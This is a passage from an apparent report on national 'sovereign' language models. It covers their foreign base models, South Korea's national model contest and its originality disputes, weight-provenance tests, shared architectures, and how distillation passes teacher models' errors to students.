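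The version of the foreign model a developer starts from also matters. Latxa starts from a version of Llama that Meta had already trained to follow instructions, so it begins with Meta's post-training as well. Japan's Swallow project built its latest small model on Alibaba's Qwen3 8B Base, which has had no post-training. The team therefore had to draw out step-by-step reasoning itself, and learning how to do so was one of its aims (Swallow LLM, 2026). A team that does its own post-training has more influence over what the model refuses and how it reasons, even if most of the model's knowledge still comes from the original developer.

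### Lineages of the main adapted models

Chae and colleagues counted two adapted models as sovereign. The Nordic model is Llama 3 with continued pre-training on Scandinavian text. Typhoon's Thai developers have used Mistral, Llama and Qwen as base models at different times.

| Model | Country | Foreign bases |
|---|---|---|
| Typhoon | Thailand | Mistral 7B, Llama 3, Qwen2.5 |
| AI Sweden's Llama | Sweden | Llama 3 |
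| K2 Think | UAE | Qwen2.5 |
| Sarvam-M | India | Mistral Small |
| SEA-LION | Singapore | Llama 3 and 3.1, Gemma 2 and 3, Qwen3 |
| Latam-GPT | Chile and partners | Llama 3.1 |
| Namazu | Japan | Models from Meta and DeepSeek, then Kimi K2.6 |
| Swallow | Japan | Llama, then Qwen3 among others |
| Shisa V2 | Japan | Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Phi-4 |
| Poro 2 | Finland | Llama 3.1 |
| Latxa | Spain (Basque Country) | Llama |

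Latam-GPT is a typical case. CENIA, the Chilean centre that leads the project, says the model inherits the general abilities of Llama 3.1 70B. Continued pre-training on Latin American data then specialised it, and fine-tuning improved its conversation and its performance on regional tasks. Featherless AI's *Llama 3.1 70B LatamGPT SFT 1.0* (2026) gives a publication date of 29 May 2026, nearly two years after Meta released the base model. Meta's licence still applies to Latam-GPT.

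Cost explains much of this choice. *LatamGPT* (Florez, 2026) estimates the computation needed to train a 70-billion-weight model from scratch on 2 trillion tokens, using a standard rule of six operations per weight per token. The total is 8.4 × 10²³ operations, which the slides equate to 39 days on 128 H200 graphics processors. To finish in that time, each processor would have to sustain almost 2 quadrillion operations a second, close to an advertised maximum for the chip. Training runs often reach less than half of the maximum, so several months would be a safer guess. By the same rule, training Poro 2 on 165 billion tokens took about a twelfth of the computation.

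Sakana AI has changed base models as better ones appeared. *Sakana AI Begins Work on Sawara, Japan's Homegrown Foundation Model* (Faisal, 2026) describes the company's Namazu model as a fine-tuned version of models from Meta and DeepSeek, while Sakana AI names Kimi K2.6 as the base of the version it now sells to developers. The company adapted Kimi K2.6 with its own data and tuned it to refuse less often on certain topics. Its chief executive, David Ha, told TechCrunch that open-weight models "are usually biased towards their creators". A team that keeps its local data can repeat the adaptation on a new base if a supplier stops releasing weights. But the inherited errors change with the base, so tests of an old version may not reliably predict how the new one behaves.

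Some developers that started by adapting foreign models later trained their own. Sarvam AI moved from Mistral's weights to Sarvam 105B, which it trained from scratch. The university behind K2 Think replaced Qwen with its own base for the second version, and Sakana's planned Sawara would be a similar step. Others went the opposite way. AI Singapore trained the first SEA-LION models itself before turning to Llama, Gemma and Qwen. AI Sweden built GPT-SW3 before it adapted Llama, and the first Poro was also trained from scratch. A strong free base can be hard for a small team to beat, so a country that has trained a model from scratch once may not do so again.

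Developers sometimes call a model sovereign even when they build it on foreign weights. The software developer Simon Willison reports that the makers of Shisa V2 405B argue for homegrown AI partly for geopolitical resilience and independence. Their model starts from Meta's largest Llama 3.1. By contrast, Spain's *ALIA-40b Model Card* describes a multilingual model pre-trained from scratch and released with its training scripts.

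### How many national models are adapted

Counterpoint Research's *Sovereign AI LLM Research Report* (2026) covers more than 80 countries and separates "foundational" models from adapted ones. Of the report's 170 active models, 56% are adaptations of existing open models, according to Middle East AI News' *Falcon H1 tops new global sovereign AI index*. South Korea has the largest share of the foundational models, at 17%, and Japan has 11%. Iran still relies mainly on adapted open models, according to MITSMR Middle East's *Why Sovereign Infrastructure Is Emerging as the Next Competitive Advantage*.

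The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, counts only government-backed projects outside the United States and China. Its list in *The Rise of Sovereign AI* had about 63 model projects as of June 2026. Of these, 25 name the model they started from and 21 trained from scratch, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024. The origin of at least 17 others is unclear. The from-scratch share is a third of all the projects, or about half of those with a known origin. *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (CNAS, 2026) puts it at about 40%. The unclear cases probably include more adaptations than original models, since a team that trained from scratch has good reason to announce it.

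Adapted models are less varied than the number of projects suggests. Llama appears in 14 of the 25 projects that name a base, so a flaw in Llama could affect all 14. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, which used an earlier version of the same data, found 36 uses of a base model across 23 projects, because several projects used more than one. American companies supplied the base model in nearly two thirds of those uses. All the French base models came from Mistral, and all the Chinese ones were Alibaba's Qwen models.

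### Chinese models as a second common base

Chinese bases were largely absent from the index before 2025. By mid-2026, CNAS had found Qwen in projects in Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates. Kazakhstan's AlemLLM was built with direct technical help from the Chinese company 01.AI, reportedly on a proprietary Chinese base. The count of six countries is probably too low because it omits Japan, where Swallow and Namazu both now use Chinese weights.

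Chinese open models' share of general use has also grown, from 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% within about a year, according to ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage*. The figures come from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, and its customers are more likely than most people to compare models.

A second family of base models gives countries more choice of supplier, but it is less certain how much it adds to the diversity of errors. Two national models that both start from Qwen would probably share many mistakes, and a Qwen-based model may still have much in common with a Llama-based one, since shared weights explain only part of the error agreement that Kim and colleagues measured. Relying on Chinese bases also carries licensing and access risks. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) notes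 that a company earning more than $20 million a year from hosting models must negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot to offer Kimi K3. It also warns that a laboratory that publishes its weights today may stop. Alibaba has already kept Qwen4-Max closed.

### The Korean contest

South Korea has argued about foreign weights more publicly than any other country. In June 2025 its government announced a contest to build a national foundation model, aiming for at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. Fifteen groups applied, and in August the government chose five: Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and Upstage. According to Kan and colleagues, the state would lend the teams graphics processors, buy them data and drop one team about every six months until two remained. The total budget was about $350 million.

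According to Digital Today, the rules called for a domestic model whose developers had done everything from design to pre-training, and excluded fine-tuned versions of foreign models. AJP's *Korea's indigenous AI model project faces debate over use of open-source components* points out that the rules didn't explicitly require training from scratch without outside components. The teams presented their first models on 30 December 2025, and within days three of the five faced accusations of borrowing from China.

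Critics said that Upstage and SK Telecom had used inference code, the software that runs a finished model, from Zhipu and DeepSeek respectively. Both companies replied that this code is separate from the model and that its open licences allow reuse. Naver's case involved weights. Its model used the vision encoder, the network that turns an image into numbers the language model can process, from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-VL. AJP reports that the two encoders' weights had a cosine similarity of 99.5%. Naver acknowledged the borrowing and said it had comparable technology of its own but had chosen Qwen's for compatibility.

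On 15 January 2026 the science ministry announced the first results, based on benchmarks (40 points), expert review (35) and user tests (25). LG came first with 90.2 points, against an average of 79.7. On scores alone only NC AI would have gone out, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Unexpected Exit in First Evaluation* (2026), but the ministry disqualified Naver as well. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* sets out the test of originality it applied:

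1. Technically, the team must train the model from scratch with its own architecture, data and learning process, though it may use open-source tools.
2. As a matter of policy, no outside licence may limit the country's control of the model.
3. Ethically, the team must be transparent and follow open-source licence rules.

Naver failed the first part because it hadn't trained the encoder from newly initialised weights. It said the Qwen encoder played a minimal role, but the evaluation had already begun by then, and the ministry did not consider this explanation. Kan and colleagues argue in Naver's defence that the government did not decide what teams could borrow until after they had submitted their models. Kyung-jeon Lee, a professor at Kyung Hee University, told Digital Today that what matters is the right to modify and run a model independently. By that standard Naver had a reasonable case,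 since the encoder's licence allows free use and modification.

The encoder affects diversity only when the input includes an image. If Qwen misreads a smudged digit on a scanned invoice, Naver's model may well misread it too, because the same weights turn the image into numbers. The ministry's rule treats a borrowed component as a failure of the whole model, which makes sense as a test of national capability but is too blunt to predict shared errors.

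### How weight comparisons mislead

The charge against Upstage was more serious. KoreaTechDesk reports that Ko Suk-hyun, chief executive of the Korean company Sionic AI, found a cosine similarity of 96.8% between the LayerNorm parameters of Upstage's Solar Open 100B and those of Zhipu's GLM-4.5-Air. He suggested that Upstage might have fine-tuned the Chinese model. This is much weaker evidence than Naver's 99.5%, even though the two figures are close.

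Cosine similarity treats two lists of numbers as arrows and measures whether they point the same way. For lists a and b it is

Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²)

Cosine similarity is 1 for identical lists of numbers and 0 for lists that are at right angles when treated as vectors. Most weights in a language model scatter around zero, with positives and negatives roughly in balance. Two unrelated lists of a million such weights typically have a similarity within about 0.001 of zero, so a score of 0.995 could hardly be a coincidence. Naver's score might fall slightly short of 1 because the weights were lightly retrained or because the comparison used slightly different versions.

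LayerNorm parameters, which rescale the signals that pass between layers, behave differently. Developers commonly start them all at 1, and most are still positive after training, so two unrelated lists point in broadly the same direction. For example, (1.0, 1.2, 0.8) and (1.2, 0.8, 1.0) have a cosine similarity of 0.96, although the numbers rise and fall in different places. For long unrelated lists with the same average m and standard deviation s, the expected similarity is 1/(1 + (s/m)²). If s is 18% of m, the result is about 0.97, which is what Ko found.

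The fix is to subtract each list's average before comparing them, which turns cosine similarity into the Pearson correlation. The two short lists then score −0.5, and long unrelated lists score about 0. Upstage ran this analysis and reported no overlap in the patterns. Lim Sung-bin, a statistician at Korea University, also said that cosine similarity alone cannot establish plagiarism.

Upstage also made a less convincing claim, that only 0.0004% of its model's parameters matched Zhipu's. That is about 400,000 of 100 billion parameters, roughly the number of LayerNorm parameters in a model of this size. The figure may therefore be just the share of the model that Ko examined, which does not show that the rest is original.

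The best evidence came from the training records. On 2 January 2026, Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, held a public session in Seoul and presented logs, checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and curves of the training loss (a measure of prediction error). A model with random weights gives every token about the same probability, so with a vocabulary of 160,000 tokens, the size SK Telecom used, its loss starts near the natural logarithm of 160,000, or about 12. The loss of a model that started from trained weights would begin much lower, or fall much faster if its developer had changed the tokenizer. Upstage's curve started high and declined gradually. A consistent series of checkpoints is harder to fake than a log because a reviewer can load each one and measure its loss.

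Upstage went through to the second round. The ministry told The Asia Business Daily that evaluators had criticised Upstage for failing to credit open-source models and had made similar comments about SK Telecom. It said this lowered both teams' marks but didn't disqualify them. On 27 January a senior official clarified that teams could use open models as references if they proved their own ability with evidence such as training logs. An industry representative said that all five original teams had apparently started from Chinese architectures, according to The Asia Business Daily's *"Reference Allowed"... Government Proposes a Compromise*. Training records can't rule out that kind of influence or distillation.

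### Tracing a model's ancestry

Simple comparisons of weights can also miss a real copy. The order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, so a developer can shuffle them along with their connections without changing any output. This moves the weights to different positions, and their cosine similarity to the original can fall to nearly zero.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses the arbitrary order to test whether two models began from independent random weights. The test compares many shuffled copies of one model with the second model. If the two models began independently, the unshuffled original should be no more similar to the second model than the copies are. With 99 copies, the original would then be the most similar by chance only once in a hundred times, and more copies allow a stricter test. The method correctly identified every related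 pair among 210 pairs of open-weight models, including pairs that had diverged through long fine-tuning.

A developer can defeat this version by deliberately shuffling a model's neurons. A second version first matches neurons that respond to inputs in similar ways. It doesn't give exact probabilities, but it still works when a developer has tried to disguise a model, and it can identify which parts two models share. The researchers used it to trace how Meta had cut down Llama 3.1 8B to make a smaller model. This kind of test would suit a case like Naver's, in which only one part of the model is foreign.

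Both methods need the weights, which aren't available for closed models. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that needs only outputs. It gives the same prompts to a suspected descendant, its possible parent and a set of unrelated models, then checks whether the suspect's next tokens match the parent's unusually often. Across more than 600 models, 90% to 95% of the models it flagged were real descendants, and it found 80% to 90% of all descendants. The models had at most 4 billion weights, so the test's accuracy for large national models is unknown. Distillation could also make outputs similar without shared weights. A government investigating a contestant would need to distinguish distillation from reuse of weights, but a buyer worried about shared mistakes might want to know about either.

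### The second round and after

Motif Technologies, a start-up with fewer than 30 people, filled the vacant place in the contest. The ministry also changed the benchmarks, so that 25 of their 40 points now came from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, an international testing company, and 15 from Korea's National Information Society Agency (NIA). The index combines nine tests, including coding, physics and banking tasks (서, 2026, *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'...후발 주자 모티프 선두(종합)*). Experts also checked whether each model met a minimum standard of independence.

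*LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026) reports that Motif 3 scored 47 on the index, the best result for any model from outside the United States and China. Kan and colleagues put the total computing cost of training it at about $15 million. The ministry eliminated Motif 3 on 18 August 2026.

| Team | Intelligence Index | Benchmarks (of 40) | Experts (of 35) | Users (of 25) | Total |
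|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 35 | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 37 | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 31 | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif | 47 | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

*과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순* (최, 안 and 서, 2026) reports that the ministry published the full scores only after Motif had asked for them and the other teams had agreed. Motif's 16-point lead over LG on the index gave it an advantage of about 4 points in the contest, but Motif lost more than that to LG in the user scores alone. Vice minister Ryu Je-myung said that Motif had scored lower on usability and applicability. Kan and colleagues object that the user tests weren't blind, so famous names may have had an advantage, and that vague expert criteria such as "ecosystem impact" favour large companies.

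The contest's scoring rewards resemblance to the leading models more than local difference. Average scores and team results in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위* (서, 2026) imply that all four teams were within 0.7 points of one another on the NIA benchmark, which includes Korean among its seven subjects, so the international index accounted for nearly all of the differences in the benchmark scores. *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언* (서, 2026) reports that Lee Seung-hyun, an adjunct professor at Gachon University, proposed using such indexes only as a pass mark or with a weight of 20% to 30% at most. He argued that a higher weight would leave the national budget optimised for a foreign leaderboard. The index already had a weight of 25%. Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, which suggests that a higher score, though worth having, may somewhat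 reduce diversity.

In August, science minister Bae Kyung-hoon said the evaluation system was "lagging behind global standards", according to Nam (2026), *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*. In October the ministry confirmed that a third round would choose the final two teams, and announced a separate frontier project with about 4.7 trillion won of public investment. It planned to invite bids once parliament passed the budget and to choose the recipients around February 2027, when the third round ends, according to 이 (2026), *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다*.

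Bae later told parliament that the ministry had first considered giving the frontier work to the contest's two winners, but he feared accusations of favouritism because the new project would supply more than 10,000 graphics processors, compared with about 1,000 for each contest team (서, 2026, *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*). Ryu called it unrealistic to compete on equal terms with American companies and set a target close to the level of China's best open models (안, 2026, *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*). Bae wrote on 30 September that many Korean workplaces still use Chinese open-weight models, and that the contest's next goal should be AI that people in those workplaces choose (서, 2026, *배경훈 부총리 "독파모 계속된다…프론티어 AI에도 도전"*).

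## Models trained from scratch: shared designs and teacher models

A developer that starts from random weights can still copy a foreign model's design, train on text that foreign models generated, and use foreign models to grade its own model's answers. Technical reports for national models disclose a good deal of such borrowing.

### Designs that follow DeepSeek

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, and its design has become a common pattern for large models. It is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks called experts, and a router selects eight of them for each token. One additional expert processes every token. The model therefore uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token, whereas an ordinary dense model uses all of its weights.

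DeepSeek-V3 also compresses its attention memory. Attention lets a model use earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. To avoid repeating calculations, most models store a list of numbers for each earlier token in every layer, which takes a lot of memory for long documents. Without compression, each list in DeepSeek-V3 would contain more than 30,000 numbers. The model instead stores a summary of 576 numbers and uses it to compute attention.

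Among national models, SK Telecom's A.X K2 is probably the closest match to DeepSeek-V3 (*A.X K2 Technical Report*, 2026). Both models have 61 layers and pass 7,168 numbers per token from one layer to the next. Both divide 256 experts into eight groups, choose eight experts from at most four groups, and multiply the router's output by 2.5. For long documents, A.X K2 uses a method from a later DeepSeek model to read only the 2,048 most relevant positions.

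None of this suggests that SK Telecom copied any weights, and the company gives engineering reasons for some of the choices. It picked 256 experts, up from 192 in the previous version (*A.X K1 Technical Report*, 2026), because powers of two suit the hardware. It based the size of each expert on a published study of how such models scale. Developers who read the same research and use the same Nvidia processors may well arrive at similar numbers.

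The table compares DeepSeek-V3 with seven national models, using the developers' own figures.

| Model | Total / active weights (billions) | Training tokens (trillions) | Tokenizer | Architecture | Unusual choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 / 37 | 14.8 | Own | 256 experts, compressed attention memory | The pattern for others |
| A.X K2 (South Korea) | 688 / 33 | 8.5 | Own, five languages | 256 experts, compressed attention memory | Gates that damp extreme values |
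| Mistral Large 3 (France) | 675 / 41 | Not disclosed | Own | 128 experts, compressed attention memory | Fewer, larger experts |
| Sarvam 105B (India) | 105 / 10 | 12 | Own, for Indian languages | 128 experts, compressed attention memory | Indian scripts in the vocabulary |
| K-EXAONE (South Korea, first version) | 236 / 23 | 11 | Own | 128 experts, uncompressed memory | Most layers see only nearby text |
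| Solar Open 2 (South Korea) | 250 / 15 | 12 | Own, favours Korean | 320 experts, mostly linear attention | No explicit position signal |
| Falcon-H1 34B (UAE) | 34 / 34 | Up to 18 | Own | Dense, two mechanisms in every layer | Attention beside a recurrent network |
| Apertus 70B (Switzerland, first version) | 70 / 70 | 15 | Adapted from Mistral's | Dense | Objective that limits memorisation |

A.X K2, Mistral Large 3 and Sarvam 105B have both of DeepSeek-V3's main features, its many experts and its form of attention. K-EXAONE and Solar Open 2 also have many experts but use different forms of attention. Falcon-H1 and Apertus are dense.

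### Designs that depart from the pattern

Upstage moved from one foreign design to another between its two models. Its *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) compares the first model's settings with those of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3, GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3, and explains that the team stayed close to gpt-oss-120b and GLM-4.5 when arranging the experts. The team also found that the only component all the reference models shared was SiLU, a simple function that layers apply to their numbers. Whether models count as having the same design therefore depends on how detailed the comparison is.

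Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a much larger change for the second model. Three quarters of the layers use linear attention, which replaces the growing store of past tokens with a fixed-size summary. Very long documents then take less computation to process, but exact recall is somewhat worse, so the remaining layers keep ordinary attention. Upstage took its linear attention from Moonshot and extended it, and used the same three-to-one ratio as Moonshot's Kimi Linear and Alibaba's Qwen3.5.

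In Falcon-H1, every layer runs ordinary attention alongside Mamba-2, a recurrent network that keeps a running summary of the input (*Component-Aware Self-Speculative Decoding in Hybrid Language Models*, 2026). Qwen3.5 instead alternates between its two mechanisms from layer to layer. Falcon-H1's arrangement is still distinctive, but using a hybrid design no longer sets national models apart from the leading Chinese ones.

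The Swiss AI Initiative kept a conventional dense architecture for Apertus but changed the training objective. Ordinary pre-training penalises the model's prediction errors on every token, so the model can memorise a passage word for word if it appears many times in the data. Apertus uses the Goldfish objective, which leaves about 2% of tokens out of the penalty. The choice of which tokens to omit depends on the preceding 50 tokens, so the same ones are omitted from repeated copies of a passage. Because the model never learns those tokens from that passage, its attempts to recite it tend to diverge from the original text. The team found that this suppressed recitation even after 128 exposures, with little effect on other abilities.

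Apertus also uses a new optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, and a new activation function in place of SiLU. But it uses a foreign tokenizer, Mistral-Nemo's. The team compared it with the tokenizers of Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 on 55 languages and chose it mainly because the number of tokens it needed for the same text varied least between languages. A tokenizer determines which pieces of a word or number the model works with, though it contains no knowledge of facts.

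India's Chariot-1 changes this component the most. Its shared alphabet of 1,012 characters lets the model use similarities between languages written in different scripts. IANS reports that Chariot-1 uses up to 2.5 times fewer tokens on Indian text than OpenAI's tokenizer. The developers also train three sizes of the model together, which they say is 62% faster than training them separately. If the sizes share weights, as the name "Nested Training" suggests, the laptop version would probably be a poor check on the data-centre version.

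### Whether a different design produces different errors

Theory gives at least one good reason to expect some difference. At each token, standard linear attention multiplies parts of its summary by factors between 0 and 1, so the stored values can persist or shrink but cannot change sign. Upstage cites a proof that such a mechanism cannot solve parity, which means telling whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones.

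A factor of −1 makes it easy to tell whether a string has an even or odd number of 1s. A model can start with the value 1 and multiply it by −1 at each 1 in the string, so the result is 1 if the count is even and −1 if it is odd. Solar Open 2 therefore allows factors from −1 to 1. A model without negative factors could fail at some kinds of counting even if it had learned from the same text, although any ordinary attention layers it has may compensate.

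Tokenizers could have a similar effect on arithmetic. Upstage's tokenizer makes every digit a separate token, so it splits all numbers the same way. A tokenizer that groups digits may split 12345 into 123 and 45 but 2345 into 234 and 5, which makes it harder for the model to line up units and tens. These design differences could plausibly lead models to make different mistakes, though they don't affect factual errors such as a wrong date for a battle.

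Developers have run experiments that come close to isolating the effect of design. Upstage trained two models of 10 billion weights that differed only in architecture. The Solar Open 2 design reached 55% on MMLU, a multiple-choice academic test, after 210 billion tokens, while the older design needed 671 billion. The Swiss team trained a small version of Apertus on the exact data used for OLMo 2, an American open model. After 20,000 steps, Apertus had a training loss of about 2.75, compared with 2.84 for OLMo 2, which means it typically gave the correct token a probability about 9% higher. That experiment changed the optimizer and the training objective as well as the architecture.

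Both experiments show that a model learns faster from the same text with a better recipe. The published results are average scores and losses, so they don't show whether the model also learns different things. Upstage's pair would be well suited to testing this, since a researcher could stop training both models at 55% and count how many wrong answers they share.

Comparing successive versions of one model is less useful. 안 and 서 (2026) report in *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것"* that A.X K2 averaged 32.2 percentage points higher than A.X K1 over 14 benchmarks. SK Telecom had changed both the data and the design, so the gain can't be attributed to either one.

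*Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) removes parts of a small Falcon-H1 and a small Qwen3.5 to find out what each part contributes, testing Falcon-H1 alone under 84 conditions. Such experiments can show that two designs divide work differently among their parts. But the two models also learned from different data, and the study offers its results only as hypotheses about larger models.

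The direct evidence on shared errors still comes from large comparisons by Kim and colleagues and by Goel and colleagues, and neither group attributed a large role to architecture. Design is therefore probably a minor source of differences between models on most questions, with exceptions in counting, arithmetic and recall from long documents.

### How a teacher's mistakes pass to a student

Distillation gives a new model a more direct route to another model's mistakes. In its simplest form it has four steps:

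1. The developer collects prompts, such as exam questions, coding tasks or requests for advice.
2. The teacher writes one or more answers to each, often with its reasoning.
3. The developer discards bad answers, using an answer key, a program or another model as the judge.
4. The student trains on the answers that remain, with the same penalty as in pre-training.

Suppose the teacher gives the wrong year for a treaty in 80% of its answers. If the student gives that year with probability q, its average penalty is −0.8 ln q − 0.2 ln(1 − q), counting all correct answers as one alternative. The penalty is lowest when q is 0.8, so a student that learns perfectly will also give the wrong year 80% of the time.

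A common way to clean the data is to sample several answers and keep the most common one. With five independent samples, the majority would have the wrong year 94% of the time, so this cleaning would make the error worse. Checking against an answer key would remove the error. Answer keys are easy to obtain for mathematics, and a program can test code, but many questions about history, law or local customs have no such check.

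A model trained on a teacher model's answers also picks up the teacher's tone and refusals, because they are part of those answers. The Swiss AI Initiative searched its post-training data for brand names such as "OpenAI" and "Anthropic" and removed them, partly to keep Apertus from adopting other models' style or becoming confused about its own origin. A keyword filter can find answers in which a chatbot introduces itself as another company's product, but not errors such as a wrong date.

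A teacher can also influence a student by grading its answers. In A.X K2's reinforcement learning, "a strong external model", which SK Telecom does not name, writes a reference answer to each prompt, and a judge model uses it to score A.X K2's own answers. If the reference is wrong, the judge may mark down a correct answer. Goel and colleagues found that judges favour models with mistakes like their own, so training against a judge could also reward A.X K2 for sharing the judge's mistakes.

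Foreign models can even affect which questions a developer checks more strictly. To estimate the difficulty of questions for the first Solar Open, Upstage compared answers from Zhipu's GLM-4.5-Air, Qwen-3-30B and its own Solar Pro 2. It treated a question as easy if the answers agreed and hard if they diverged, and it checked the hard ones more strictly. If all three models shared a misconception, Upstage would tend to treat the question as easy and check it less strictly.

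### Declared teachers in national models

Developers describe these practices openly, though they often leave out the teachers' names.

| Model | Declared synthetic or teacher-written data | Source of that data |
|---|---|---|
| Solar Open 1 | 4.5 trillion of 19.7 trillion pre-training tokens | Solar Pro 2 and other open models |
| Solar Open 2 | 60% of the main pre-training mix | Not named |
| A.X K1 | Explanations, reasoning and many post-training answers | Open models, some of them SK Telecom's |
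| A.X K2 | New synthetic text and reference answers for grading | "Stronger" open models, SK Telecom's own, an unnamed external model |
| Apertus (first version) | Answers for preference training, parts of the instruction data | Llama, Qwen and Apertus itself, among others |

Upstage trained Solar Open 1 on about four times as much synthetic text as general Korean text. It raised the synthetic share from 10% at the start of pre-training to 64% in a later phase, citing a shortage of good Korean text. Synthetic text doesn't always come from a teacher model's own knowledge. The model may only rephrase a web page, which can preserve the page's facts but may also introduce errors.

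For SK Telecom's A.X K1, a small in-house model rephrased Korean web pages, while other models wrote explanations of topics drawn from textbooks and users' questions. The company says the explanations were meant to draw out the "parametric knowledge stored within teacher models", meaning what those models learned in training. Training on these explanations clearly risks passing the teachers' errors on to A.X K1, because there may be no original document to correct them.

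The company also used machine translation to make up for a shortage of Korean reasoning examples. About 36% of A.X K1's 7.5 million supervised fine-tuning examples were in Korean. Some came from Korean competitions and professional exams, while others were synthetic, produced with the help of translation and open models. A model trained on examples translated from English can learn Korean wording along with American assumptions about things like how a court or a tax return works.

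Translation can hide overlap as well. The Swiss team compared its post-training data with the benchmarks it planned to use and found translated versions of hundreds of test problems. A search for identical documents would have missed them. If they had stayed in the data, they would have inflated Apertus's scores without making the model better at new problems.

Apertus is carefully documented, but its preference training still depended closely on foreign teacher models. Two Llama models and three Qwen models answered about 450,000 prompts. For each ordinary prompt, a reward model built on Llama 3.1 scored these answers and ten from Apertus. The team then picked one answer that scored above all ten of Apertus's and one that scored near the bottom of Apertus's range. For prompts on controversial subjects, the team judged the answers against a Swiss charter of principles. This brought national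 values into the grading, but foreign models still wrote many of the answers.

Developers have few teacher models to choose from. Upstage used only open models for Solar Open 1's synthetic data, partly to comply with licences, and the Swiss team required licences that permit commercial use. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors. A developer that respects these terms will probably use the same few families as others do, mainly Llama, Qwen, GLM and DeepSeek. Ready-made datasets narrow the choice further. About 11% of Apertus's instruction examples came from Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron collection, and SK Telecom took prompts from the same collection for A.X K1's reinforcement learning.

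### Programs that avoid outside teachers

According to Mistral's report, the company trained its first reasoning model, Magistral (2025), by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, without reasoning examples from another developer's teacher model. This training can still leave a faulty reasoning habit uncorrected if it doesn't affect the final answer, but the habit comes from Mistral's own model rather than another developer's.

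Upstage used in-house teachers for the last stage of Solar Open 2. It trained twelve specialists in areas such as mathematics, coding, search and safety, then combined their skills in one model. The student writes an answer, and the specialist for that subject supplies its own probabilities for each token. For every position, the penalty is

Σ s(v) ln[s(v)/t(v)]

where s(v) and t(v) are the probabilities that the student and the specialist give to token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If the student splits its probability evenly between two tokens and the specialist splits it 90 to 10, the penalty is 0.51. It falls to zero when the two agree.

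This stage adds no new foreign teacher, but it can pass on anything the specialists learned earlier. Upstage does not disclose what makes up its general fine-tuning data. Its examples for office tasks came from "capable agent models" that it does not name. Using an in-house teacher therefore guarantees independence only if the teacher's own training data were independent.

Nobody has published a controlled measurement of how much performance a national model loses by avoiding foreign teacher models altogether. In a related test, the Swiss team removed post-training data with unsuitable licences. The average score of an 8-billion-weight model on 13 benchmarks fell from 0.443 to 0.417. Its score on one version of MMLU fell by half, while its score on a test of common misconceptions rose slightly. The filter also removed human-written data, so the result shows the effect of having less data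 to choose from rather than the effect of avoiding teacher models.

### The dispute over Claude

Distillation is more contentious when the teacher model's owner hasn't consented. On 23 February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's abilities through more than 16 million exchanges.

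| Company | Exchanges alleged | What Anthropic says the company sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, censorship-safe replies to sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Reasoning, coding, use of tools and computers |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding and use of tools |

Anthropic said it had identified the companies from IP addresses, account details and patterns in the requests, and that MiniMax had redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. None of the three companies had responded to requests for comment when the first news reports appeared. DeepSeek had addressed a similar suspicion, that it had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, when its paper on the reasoning model R1 appeared in *Nature* in 2025. It denied doing so deliberately, but acknowledged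 that the web pages in its base model's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

Anthropic reported the number of requests, and outsiders can't tell how many of the answers were used in training. SK Telecom used about 9 million examples to fine-tune A.X K2. MiniMax's alleged 13 million exchanges would be enough for a set that size, while DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 would supply less than 2% of it. But fine-tuning on just 1,000 reasoning examples from a Google model, a collection called s1K, substantially improved a Qwen model's mathematics. A developer can also use grading requests to train a judge model, which can then grade many more answers than the requests contained.

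The allegations matter for diversity beyond China. If a Chinese open model was trained on Claude's outputs and then used to generate training data for a Korean or European model, some of Claude's mistakes could reach a national model whose developers had never used Claude. Those developers would have no practical way to discover this from the Chinese model's licence or weights. Any developer that trains on recent web text could also pick up another model's outputs unintentionally, as DeepSeek's statement about web pages describes.

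### Hidden traits and shared starting points

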